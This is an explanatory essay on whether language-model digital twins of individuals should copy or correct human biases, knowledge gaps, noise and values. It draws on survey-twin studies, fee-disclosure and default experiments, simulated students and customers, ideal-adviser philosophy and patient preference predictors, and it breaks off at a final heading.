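# Should digital twins reproduce human errors or correct them?

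## Digital twins and the ways people depart from rational standards

A digital twin, in the sense used here, is a large language model given detailed information about one real person and told to respond as that person would. (Engineers use the same term for a running computer model of a particular engine or building.) Researchers survey twins instead of the people they represent, companies test products and messages on them, and some developers want twins that negotiate or work on a person's behalf. In all of these uses, the builder has to decide whether the twin should copy the person's mistakes or correct them. People stay with bad deals, misjudge probabilities, guess at facts and change their answers from one month to the next, while the model often has the facts they lack and can do the sums they get wrong.

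### How a twin is built

Digital twins grew out of cruder simulations. In 2023 Argyle and colleagues used language models to simulate samples of survey respondents in *Out of One, Many*, and the economist John Horton proposed treating the models as simulated economic agents, which he called *homo silicus*. These simulations often describe a respondent by a few traits, such as age, race and party. If the persona prompt, the text about a person in the model's input, contains only those traits, everyone who shares them gets the same stand-in. A twin's persona prompt describes one actual person at length, so researchers can ask that person the same question and compare the answers.

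Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in detail in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They first circulated the study as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and revised it in 2026 with a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In the study, 1,052 American adults each spent about two hours talking to an automated voice interviewer. The interviewer followed a script from the earlier American Voices Project, beginning with a request for the participant's life story, and generated about 80 follow-up questions per interview. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, from religion to public spending), completed a personality inventory, played five games for real money and took part in five published experiments.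 Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To query a twin, the researchers give the model the person's interview transcript, their other survey answers, or both, with the instruction to "answer each survey question exactly as this person would". They then ask up to four new questions with answer options, and the model must return one of the options for each question word for word. The researchers compare that choice with the person's own. They leave the person's answer to the question being tested out of the persona prompt, and they removed 27 survey items that were too similar to something in the interview script.

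This method leaves the model itself unchanged, and the builder simulates a different person by swapping the text. The alternative is fine-tuning, in which the builder adjusts the model's internal parameters using examples of people's answers. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller open model on other participants' answers to the target questions, and its accuracy on the survey rose from 69.0% to 75.2%.

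With interview and survey answers combined, the Claude twins picked the person's own answer 72.8% of the time. Persona prompts with demographics alone reached 60.4%, and always naming the most common answer in the sample, which involves no simulation, reached 59.3%. The participants themselves repeated their own answer only 79.5% of the time. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI clones of personality, explains that the widely quoted figure of 85% from the 2024 version is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, and that demographics alone scored about 70% on the same scale. Dividing the newer figures in the same way gives roughly 92% for the full twin and 75% for naming the most common answer, so most of the full twin's score can be matched without any information about the individual.

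In the money games, the extra material did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins given the most material were off by 0.29 on average in predicting a person's choice, compared with 0.27 for demographic twins and 0.28 for predicting the sample mean. The twins leaned towards whichever choice earned the most money, and two hours of interview did not change this. Researchers call this tendency hyper-rationality, meaning that a simulation gives more correct, or more normatively approved, answers than the people it simulates.

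Three of the researchers behind the study have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, and a fourth holds equity in it. Its customers include the drinks maker Suntory, the Brazilian bank Itaú and the American pharmacy chain CVS Health. CVS Health tests messages and service designs on twins that draw on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 people (CVS Health, 2026), and IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026) reports that the company uses over 100,000 twins. Another bank used customer twins to help personalise its offers in a test with about 330,000 customers. Response rates rose for two kinds of offer, but *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that the comparison does not isolate the AI's contribution.

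Pollsters have been more careful. Gallup has made twins of about 1,000 members of its panel, but Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, rule out using them for its published population estimates. YouGov (2026) sells a product in which twins answer immediately and live panellists then check the result. Pew Research Center has experimented with simulated respondents but reports only real people's answers.

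The model underneath a twin is usually trained in two stages. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. This objective rewards truth only indirectly. Where people commonly write something false, a good predictor should produce the false continuation because it is the likely one. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example instructions with good replies, human ratings of its answers, and rewards for such things as correct solutions. The assistant is more useful than the base model and less like the people who wrote the text. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that the traits customers want in an assistant, such as positivity and subservience, pull it away from typical human behaviour, and that a model trained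 to be harmless may censor biases that people really have. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, use "base LLM" differently, to mean the off-the-shelf assistant a twin runs on, post-training included.

### Normative and descriptive models

To call an answer mistaken, one needs a normative standard, which is a rule for how people ought to judge or choose. One such standard is probability theory, under which a person should never rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Another is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. An even chance of £100 or nothing has an expected value of 0.5 × £100 + 0.5 × £0 = £50, so by this standard one should prefer it to a sure £45.

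Many people would take the £45. A descriptive model is an account of how people actually judge and choose, and a good one predicts that they will. Their choice isn't evidence against expected value, which is a standard for choosing rather than a prediction of what people choose. It isn't clearly a mistake either. Expected utility theory, a more permissive standard, lets people weigh money by what it is worth to them, so someone for whom the first £45 matters much more than the next £55 can take the sure £45 without error. Calling a choice irrational therefore always requires naming the standard it violates.

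"Bias" has two meanings that are easily confused here. Psychologists use it to mean a cognitive bias, which is a systematic departure from a stated normative standard in a predictable direction. Anthis and colleagues use "simulation bias" to mean a systematic inaccuracy in how a simulation represents a group of people. If the English hold a mistaken view of the French, an accurate simulation of the English has to reproduce the mistake, and a simulation that corrects it is biased in this second sense.

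### Bias, ignorance, noise and values

Denise, a hypothetical customer, has never changed her energy supplier. She pays the company's default tariff, which costs her £180 a year more than another tariff for the same gas and electricity. She has known about the cheaper tariff since last winter and would rather have the money, and switching would take twenty minutes.

If that is the whole story, Denise shows a cognitive bias. She departs from a modest standard, which is to take the cheaper of two options that differ only in price if the saving is worth the effort. The direction of her departure is predictable, because people tend to stay with whatever option they start with. Her case alone proves little, since she might have heard bad things about the other company, so researchers establish the bias by comparing groups. Peng and colleagues, for instance, compared the share of people who stayed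 in a green energy plan when it was their default with the share who chose the same plan when their default was a different one. If the default had no effect, the two shares would match.

A quiz asks Denise how many African countries belong to the United Nations. She guesses 35, but the answer is 54. She is wrong because she never learned the number, not because she reasoned badly. This is a knowledge gap, a fact or skill that the person lacks and the model has. A persona prompt will seldom mention the gap, and the model has the answer regardless. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) put this question to twins of about 2,000 Americans, and 98.8% of the twins answered 54. The question was meant to test anchoring, the drift of people's estimates towards a number they have just seen. Anchoring requires some ignorance of the answer, so a twin that has the fact loses the bias too.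 Anyone who wants to reproduce the bias has to deal with the twin's extra knowledge first.

In a March survey, Denise rates her confidence in the press as 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. In April she rates it 3, though nothing has happened in between to change her mind. This is noise, unsystematic variation in a person's answers to the same question, and it is common. Participants in a study by Park and colleagues changed roughly one survey answer in five within two weeks, although few of their attitudes should have changed in that time.

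A little notation shows how noise differs from the first two. Write Denise's answer on a given day as *y* = *m* + *e*, where *m* is her average answer over many askings and *e* is the day's scatter, which averages out to zero. If the question has a correct answer *s*, her average squared error is

(*m* − *s*)² + Var(*e*).

The first term is the lasting part, and it can come from a bias or a gap; the formula does not distinguish between them. The second term is noise. Confidence in the press has no *s*, so only the noise remains for that question. A twin's accuracy can also exceed a person's consistency with herself. If a twin always returned *m*, its mean squared error in predicting her next answer would be Var(*e*). Using her previous answer as the prediction would double that error, because both answers contain noise.

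Finally, Denise gives £60 a month to the hospice that looked after her mother. She would give nothing if she were maximising her own payoff, but the rules of probability and consistent choice don't require her to care only about her own money, and most people care about more than that. In the dictator game, where one player divides a sum with a stranger who has no say, Toubia and colleagues' participants gave away 39% on average.

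In one of the games that Park and colleagues used, each of four players holds $4 and may put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenters double and share out equally. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor and gives the other three players $1.50 in total. A player who cares only about her own earnings therefore contributes nothing. But if she values a dollar for someone else at a fraction *a* of a dollar for herself, contributing is the better choice whenever 0.50 + 1.50*a* is greater than 1, or *a* is greater than one third. A player who contributes for this reason has different values from the self-interested player but reasons just as well.

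Park and colleagues score hyper-rationality in the games by how close a choice comes to the one that earns the most, so their measure counts ordinary generosity as a departure from rationality. A twin of Denise that keeps the hospice money has replaced her values with someone else's, rather than corrected an error.

### What twins do and what they should do

Experiments can show whether twins reproduce Denise's tariff, her wrong guess, her wavering and her generosity, but they can't settle on their own whether twins should. The two questions are easily confused. Toubia and colleagues found that their twins matched some of people's poor choices and missed others, and went straight on to ask whether twins should be seen as "improved" humans or as models that also copy human lapses and gaps. Peng and colleagues suggest that, since twins behave like better-informed versions of people, they may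 be more promising as "well-informed advisors" than as carbon copies. That is a sensible suggestion for using an imperfect tool, but it does not show that the twin's answer is the one the person would want. The hospice money is a reason for doubt, because an adviser who tells Denise to stop giving understands the payoffs but misjudges what she wants.

Whether a twin should reproduce a person's errors depends largely on who is using it. A regulator who wants to know how many households will move to a cheaper tariff needs a twin that stays on the more expensive one when Denise would. If Denise hands her bills over to the twin, she presumably wants it to switch her to the cheaper tariff.

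Three positions on the second question have serious defenders. The first is that a twin should reproduce the person's errors, because a simulation without them no longer predicts or represents anyone. The second is that it should act as an improved version of the person, choosing what she would choose if she knew the facts and reasoned properly, with her values unchanged. The third rejects the premise, shared by the first two, that the textbook biases are errors. It holds that many of them are reasonable ways of coping with limited time and information, so a twin without them would often be a worse guide both to what the person will do and to what she ought to do.

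## The case for reproducing people's errors

If a digital twin is meant to predict what a person will do, its answer is correct only if it matches the person's, even when the person is making a mistake. If Denise would stay on an expensive tariff, a twin that switches to a cheaper one has predicted her behaviour wrongly, even though switching is the better choice. Defenders of this position want behavioural fidelity, meaning that a simulation's responses should match those of the people it simulates, errors included.

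### What a prediction aims at

The target of such a twin is a probability distribution:

P(response | question, person, circumstances).

The bar means "given". The distribution assigns a probability to every response a particular person might give to one question in particular circumstances. Those circumstances include anything that could sway her, such as which option is already ticked or what she has just read. Suppose that when Denise's supplier writes to her in January, she has a 0.9 probability of staying on her tariff and a 0.1 probability of switching. The twin has to reproduce those two probabilities.

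No correct answer appears in the expression, and none appears in a standard way of scoring forecasts either. Call the person's true distribution *P* and the twin's forecast *Q*. The twin pays a penalty of −log *Q*(*r*) when the person gives response *r*, so it loses most when it gave a low probability to what she actually did. Its expected penalty is

H(*P*) + KL(*P* ‖ *Q*).

H(*P*) measures how unpredictable the person is, which no twin can change. KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and it is zero only when *Q* equals *P*. With natural logarithms, the expected penalty is 0.33 for a twin that gives Denise a 0.9 probability of staying and 2.08 for a corrected twin that gives her a 0.9 probability of switching. Probability theory determines how to score the twin here, but not what Denise ought to do.

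Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, likewise says that a simulated survey respondent or customer should estimate what people would say in a given context, and adds that it is "not a normatively aligned agent".

By the same standard, a simulation is also less faithful if it errs too much. In *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) count as a failure a model whose trades returned 28% when human traders made 39%. Making a twin generally less competent doesn't make it faithful, because each mistake has to be one the person would make.

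### Testing a fee disclosure

Many businesses add charges to their advertised prices, and many customers don't know what the charges are for. Peng and colleagues asked 400 Americans about 19 such charges, including hotel resort fees and the "concession recovery" fees of car rental firms. Each participant saw six charges and picked each one's definition from four options. Participants chose correctly 51.75% of the time, while their digital twins did so 99.88% of the time.

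An example with invented numbers shows what this does to a policy test. Two hotels are equally good. The Grand advertises a room at £100 and adds a compulsory £30 resort fee on the last page of the booking. The Plaza charges £115 with nothing to add. Of 1,000 travellers, 500 know about resort fees and book the Plaza, while the other 500 book the Grand and pay £15 more than they needed to. A regulator is considering a rule that would make the Grand show the full £130 from the start. If 400 of the 500 uninformed travellers would notice and change hotels, the rule saves travellers

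1,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 × £15 = £6,000.

If complying costs £2,000, the rule is worth having.

Now the regulator tests the rule on corrected twins. All 1,000 have the definition of a resort fee, so all of them book the Plaza both before and after the rule. The 0.5 in the calculation becomes 0, the saving disappears, and the rule appears to cost £2,000 and do nothing. The twins predict bookings with the rule fairly well, putting 1,000 travellers in the Plaza when the true number is 900, but they badly overestimate bookings without it, at 1,000 instead of 500. Disclosure works by telling people something they didn't know, so the regulator needs to test it on twins who start out without that knowledge.

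A builder could easily miss the problem because people and twins in the same study gave the fees almost identical average ratings for fairness, 3.28 and 3.27 on a seven-point scale. But Peng and colleagues showed participants the correct definition of each fee before asking how fair it was. The twins therefore matched people who had just learned what they were paying for, and this isn't evidence that they would match people who hadn't.

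### Defaults and demand

Defaults raise the same difficulty. A corrected twin with settled preferences chooses the same energy plan whichever one is the default, so a test on such twins will always show that defaults have no effect. In their green energy experiment, Peng and colleagues found a large default effect among people but detected none among the twins.

Corrected twins can also make a policy look better than it is. When the same researchers prompted people and their twins to think about accuracy before sharing entertainment headlines, only the twins became more discerning. A government that tested a reminder and a default on corrected twins would be inclined to choose the reminder, even where the default would work better on people.

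Sellers need forecasts that account for their customers' inertia and confusion. Denise's supplier has to buy gas for everyone who will still be on the default tariff next winter, and a forecast from corrected twins would show all of those customers leaving. Toubia and colleagues found that their twins bought less as prices rose, as real buyers do, but perfectly rational buyers would do the same, so this test can't show whether twins reproduce human errors. Real and rational buyers differ when a shop adds a third product that is plainly worse than one of the two already on sale. The addition tends to draw real buyers towards the product that beats it, which psychologists call the attraction effect. A rational buyer ignores an option she would never choose, so corrected twins would misforecast sales of the original two products.

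### Simulated students and simulated customers

Some simulations used in teaching are meant to reproduce errors. Trainee teachers practise on simulated pupils, and test designers use them to estimate how hard a question is. These pupils are usually invented rather than twins of real children, but they need to make realistic mistakes for the same reason a twin would. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 26 for 52 − 38 instead of 14, because 5 − 3 is 2 and 8 − 2 is 6. A teacher who understands her mistake can predict that she will get 44 for 83 − 47. If the simulated pupil gives the correct answer, 36, or a random wrong number, the trainee can't practise diagnosing the mistake.

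Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, use the term "competence paradox" for the difficulty of making a broadly capable model behave like someone who has learned only part of a subject. They require a simulated student to apply its misconception wherever it is relevant and otherwise to perform at the student's level, without expert shortcuts or random mistakes. Its errors should follow from what the student has and hasn't learned. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, add that the misconception must stay stable throughout the conversation, since a real one is a persistent pattern of reasoning.

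Simulated pupils tend to break these requirements by being too good. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils. In the subtraction exercise, 66.9% of the departures from a pupil's assigned profile involved knowledge or methods the pupil should not have had. In another 12.4%, the pupil recognised its own misconception, or learned something, when the profile ruled that out. The researchers had selected conversations with at least one departure, so the figures show what kinds of departure occurred but not how common departures are. If a pupil corrects itself after a muddled explanation, the trainee may conclude that the explanation worked. According to *StudentSim* (2026), Martynova and colleagues found that instructors also thought simulated students too attentive and too sophisticated in their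 language.

Developers of AI assistants need simulated customers who are as hard to deal with as real ones. In a common test, τ-bench, an assistant handles requests to an airline and an online shop while a second model plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave all their details at once, and they often politely tried another approach where a person would have complained. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. A company relying on the simulator with the highest success rate would expect its assistant to fail about 22 customers in 100, but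 with people it fails about 36.

Few of these habits are cognitive biases. Leaving out an order number or losing one's temper violates no rule of probability, but a simulation without such behaviour still gives the wrong forecast. Omitting it can also make the finished product worse, because developers train assistants on conversations with simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the choice of simulator affects how well the trained assistant works with people.

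A simulated user can be harder for an assistant to deal with without being more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, describes work by Naous and colleagues, who trained models on the user's side of real conversations and found that assistants did markedly worse with them. The survey takes this as a sign that cooperative simulators hide weaknesses. But Zhou and colleagues tested four models built specifically to imitate users or human-like behaviour. Assistants did worse with these models than with people, and the researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following their assigned role. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), another comparison on the same test's shopping tasks, found that simulated users made assistants look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones.

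### The precedent in economics

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found that language models predict more rational choices than people make. They warn that policies based on these simulated choices could mislead, as economic models that assumed perfectly rational people once did. Economists had built elaborate models and policies on that assumption before the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that people depart from it often and systematically.

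One old defence of the rational model, that individual mistakes cancel out in a large population, holds for random mistakes but not for those caused by a bias or a widespread knowledge gap. In the hotel example, half of the travellers overpay whether the regulator studies a thousand of them or a million.

Assuming too much rationality is in one way more dangerous with twins, because the error is harder to notice. Critics can see an economist's assumption of rationality in the equations, whereas a twin comes with a life story and may talk like its subject. Liu and colleagues also point out that people expect others to be more rational than they really are, so a simulation that is too rational can seem perfectly human to whoever inspects it, and only a comparison with real choices will expose the error.

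Economics kept the rational model as a benchmark, and a corrected twin could have a similar role. The regulator needs both the informed choice and the actual one to calculate that uninformed travellers lose £7,500 in total. But the informed choice is useful only for judging the prediction, not for making it.

### Caricature, entrenchment and exploitation

Trying to copy errors may produce caricatures. A builder who wants a 75-year-old's twin to make realistic mistakes might have it struggle with every website, on the assumption that old people do. Existing twins already rely on such generalizations. Peng and colleagues found that twins built from hundreds of a person's answers responded more like twins built from demographics alone than like the person. In their study of fees, conservative views correlated with opposition to price regulation, and the correlation was stronger among the twins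 than among people.

This is an objection about accuracy, and supporters of fidelity can accept it entirely. A twin should match the distribution of one person's responses, not those of her age group or party, so a caricature is inaccurate. But an unflattering or unequal pattern is not always a caricature. Anthis and colleagues note that 90% of Fortune 500 executives in 2024 were men, so a simulation with equal numbers of men and women would be less accurate. A simulation in which most American pharmacists were men would be inaccurate in the other direction, because 60% are now women. The people most at risk of caricature are those whom the models represent worst. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Correcting the errors of these speakers' twins would not help them, because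 it would replace one misrepresentation with another.

The objection that copied errors will become entrenched concerns how simulations are used. If researchers simulate hiring managers to study discrimination, the simulated managers have to discriminate as real ones do, or the study will find nothing. If a company then used the same simulation to screen applicants, it would repeat the discrimination on a larger scale. Liu and colleagues propose training separate models for the two purposes. A model meant to behave as people expect of an assistant should shed human habits such as sacrificing quality to save effort, while a model meant to simulate people should keep them. This answers most of the objection, as long as developers keep the two models apart. If the simulator's answers got into the assistant's training data, the errors could still spread.

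The objection about exploitation is harder to answer, because the problem gets worse as twins become more accurate. The Grand could use the regulator's twins to test twenty layouts of its booking page and keep the one on which the fewest travellers notice the fee. Peng and colleagues quote the American government's definition of "junk fees", which includes fees "designed either to confuse or deceive consumers". An accurate twin would be a good tool for designing such fees.

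Defenders of fidelity can reply that a large hotel chain already tests layouts on its real customers, so faithful twins add more to the powers of a regulator or consumer group, which has no customers to experiment on. This argument is persuasive for simulations of crowds but much less so for twins of individuals. A company with a faithful twin of Denise could search for the offer she is likely to misjudge, without her ever knowing. A corrected twin would be no use for this, but it would also make disclosure appear to have no effect when a regulator tested it. The danger is therefore a reason to restrict who may build a twin of whom, and for what purpose, but it doesn't make a corrected twin's predictions more accurate.

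## The case for an improved version of the person

Denise could also use her own twin to check her hotel bookings or choose her energy tariff. These tasks don't require the twin to predict what she would do, and a perfect copy of her would repeat her mistake and cost her another £180.

Peng and colleagues suggested that twins that had copied people badly might do better as advisers. But the case for an improved twin would hold even if builders could copy people perfectly. People take on advisers and agents to get more of what they want, and some of their own habits get in the way. On this view, an improved twin drops the habits Denise would disown, such as her inertia over the tariff, and keeps the rest, including her gifts to the hospice.

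### What a better-informed self would advise

Some philosophers use a similar test to explain what it means for something to be good for a person. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. Railton then imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who is Lonnie with full and vivid knowledge of his body and circumstances and no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear liquids, so clear liquids are in Lonnie's interest even though he craves milk.

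In theories of this kind, called ideal-adviser theories, the ideal version of a person advises the actual person, and that advice can differ from what the ideal version would do in the same situation. Michael Smith, whose book *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives a related account of reasons for action, uses the example of a squash player who has just lost badly. A perfectly calm version of the player would walk over and shake the winner's hand. The actual player is so angry that if he walked over, he would hit the winner with his racket. The calm version would therefore advise him to stay away.

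A twin that acts for someone should follow that person's advice rather than copy their behaviour. Suppose one tariff would save Denise £200 a year but requires a monthly meter reading, with a £15 charge for each one she misses, while another would save her £180 and requires no readings. The first would be better if she never forgot, but she would miss eight readings, pay £120 in charges and save only £80, so she is better off with the second. To work this out, the twin has to predict how often she will forget, so it needs an accurate model of her faults even if it doesn't share them.

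Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, applied the same idea to the whole of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and that it should act where those extrapolated wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B overrides his decision but gets him what he wanted. Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Fred's distance is tiny because he only has to look in the box, but other extrapolations go much further.

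### Removing mistakes from preferences

Economists face the problem when they try to measure whether a policy makes people better off. They usually count people as better off when they get what they prefer, and infer those preferences from their choices. This method fails when choices depend on things that shouldn't matter. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. The median answer was $7.12. Other students, who could choose between a mug and a sum of money, valued the mug at $3.12.

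Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to work out what the person would have chosen without the mistake, and judge policies by that choice. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* made the approach famous, compare people's decisions with those they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They say they want to make people better off by those people's own judgement.

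In a 2001 paper, Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a way to calculate a person's purified preferences. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's answers to an earlier survey of hypothetical choices. The doctor interprets those answers using cumulative prospect theory, a descriptive model in which people treat a probability *p* as if it were a different number, *w*(*p*), and mind losses more than they value equal gains. The doctor then chooses the treatment using expected utility theory, the paper's normative standard.

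An invented case shows what the correction for probabilities can do. Score full health as 1 and death as 0. The patient once said that living with her condition was exactly as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. Taken at face value, her answer puts the condition at 0.9. But on Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate, people typically treat a 90% chance as if it were about 71%, so the corrected value of her condition is

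*w*(0.9) × 1 + (1 − *w*(0.9)) × 0 = 0.71.

A surgeon now offers an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. The patient would refuse, because she has said she needs a 90% chance of full health to accept such a gamble, and her answer taken at face value implies that she should. The correction lowers the required chance to 71%, which implies that she should accept. A doctor who follows the corrected figure operates anyway, on the ground that she weighed the odds wrongly.

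### Correcting the answer or the conditions

That doctor corrects the patient's answer by running her choices through a formula and acting on the result. The alternative is to correct the conditions in which she answers, by giving her the facts, time to think and perhaps someone to talk to, and then asking her again. Bleichrodt and his co-authors themselves recommend this when the patient is awake. An interviewer points out that two of her answers conflict and asks her to reconsider them. If she is unconscious or absent, a twin might be able to reconsider them for her.

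*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) develops an extreme version of this idea. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a goal by describing a process that would work out the right goal, instead of writing the goal down. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to make such a process mathematically precise. He starts with a model of one particular person. The model deliberates in an idealised setting, with vast amounts of time and computing power, and its conclusion defines the AI's goal. The AI doesn't have to run the deliberation, only to act on its best estimate of the outcome. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate way to control AI, but he thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line version, in which the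 value of a possible world is how good the person would judge it to be after idealised reflection.

The target of a predictive twin was P(response | question, person, circumstances). Correcting the answer throws this distribution away and substitutes whatever the normative standard recommends. Correcting the conditions keeps it and changes only the last term:

P(response | question, person, informed and unhurried circumstances).

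The conclusions a person would reach after reflection depend on what she is like now, so a twin that misrepresents her will also misrepresent those conclusions. If Denise's twin starts out caring only about money, a simulated year of reflection will just give it better arguments for cancelling the hospice donation. The builder needs a faithful simulation first and can then improve the circumstances in which it reflects.

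Current twins are a poor starting point. Those that Peng and colleagues built are hyper-rational and also have "implicit values partly imbued by their base LLM". For instance, they accepted algorithms in hiring more readily than the people they represented, and found targeted advertising less intrusive. Someone who hates being tracked online would get bad advice from such a twin, even if it had more facts.

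An advantage of correcting the conditions is that researchers can test the results. They can give real people the relevant facts and a week to think, record what they decide, and check whether their twins predicted it. The study of hotel and rental charges offers a small result of this kind: the twins' average fairness ratings closely matched those of people who had just read the definitions. That match provides little evidence about individuals, though, and across the whole project a twin's answers correlated only weakly with its own person's. If a twin built to give the textbook answer failed to predict its person's decision, its builder wouldn't count that as an error, because the builder decided in advance which answer was right.

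### Choosing for a patient who cannot speak

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

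In many countries, whoever decides for S should use substituted judgment, choosing what she would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided if she were able to, and a moral claim that the answer should settle the matter. Earp and colleagues report that when it is unclear which treatment is medically best, relatives predict the patient's choice only slightly better than chance. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people, and *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts the history of this idea. Critics objected that statistics about other people, however accurate, don't respect the patient's own reasons.

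Earp and colleagues responded by proposing the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. This digital twin, built only to predict treatment preferences, would be a language model fine-tuned on material the patient herself had produced, such as emails, health records and answers to questionnaires about treatment. It would report which treatment she would want, how strongly and with how much certainty, and how she would want others to make the decision, including how far to involve her family. When Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) in April 2026, no one had finished and formally tested a P4. A related predictor that uses other machine-learning methods had reached an accuracy of up to 70.6%.

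One of those critics, Ben Schwan, asked what a P4 should aim to predict. It could be the choice the patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values. Suppose a patient, Ruth, is unconscious and needs a drip and a ventilator for a week, after which she will probably recover fully. She always refused drips because needles terrified her, and she wrongly believed that people who go on a ventilator never come off it. She also told her sister that she wouldn't want to live if she could no longer recognise her family. A P4 built to predict what she would actually choose, given her fear and her false belief, will predict that she refuses both treatments. One built to predict what she would choose if she were informed and unafraid will predict that she accepts them. If the doctors expected her to survive without ever recognising her sister again, both versions would predict that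 she refuses.

Earp and colleagues favor the improved version. They think a P4 should reflect the patient's deeper values rather than "irrational fears, weakness of will, or temporary emotional states". They give the example of a patient whose morbid fear of needles stopped her from consenting to intravenous drugs.

They are clearly right about the ventilator. Ruth was wrong about a fact, and correcting it doesn't change what she cared about. Her fear of needles is a harder case. An unconscious patient won't feel the fear, so there is little reason to base the decision on it. But if Ruth instead had dementia and every injection would terrify her, the fear would be a harm, whether or not it was rational. A calm Ruth advising the frightened one might well choose less effective tablets over injections. An improved twin should therefore take the fear into account without automatically obeying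 it.

Deciding which wishes are "deeper" requires a standard. The philosopher Brudney, whose work Bioethics Today's *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* discusses, argues that asking what the patient would choose can give the morally wrong answer. How much the answer matters, he says, depends on four things: whether her values were consistent over time, whether they were consistent with each other at any one time, how far she endorsed them on reflection, and how committed she was to them. A fear of needles that Ruth always wished she could lose scores badly. A Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood transfusions may score highly on all four, even if her doctor thinks the belief behind it is false, and a twin that "corrected" that belief would overrule her religion. Consistency over time is often in doubt, because many people change their minds about life-sustaining treatment. According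 to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, this is more common for decisions that people haven't put in an advance directive, which are the decisions a P4 would have to make.

The usual way of testing such predictors doesn't suit this aim. Earp and colleagues propose asking people who still have capacity about hypothetical cases and comparing their answers with the P4's predictions. If Ruth had taken part, she would have refused the ventilator, and the researchers would have marked a P4 wrong for correctly allowing for her misunderstanding. To test an improved twin fairly, researchers would have to explain ventilators to participants before asking them.

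Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, doubts that a P4 is worth building. If Ruth's emails show what she wanted, her family should read them, along with the dates and context that fine-tuning strips away. If the emails don't show it, the P4 will fill the gap with patterns from its general training and present the result in Ruth's style. Marchegiani would instead have software retrieve her relevant statements word for word, for her family and doctors to weigh.

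This criticism is particularly damaging to an improved twin. When the twin contradicts something Ruth said, her sister can't tell whether it has corrected a mistake or answered without evidence. Still, retrieval alone would give the family a series of refusals with no explanation, and someone would have to work out that they came from fear and a false belief. A P4 could suggest that interpretation, provided it also shows the family the statements it relies on.

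### How much a person can learn and still be herself

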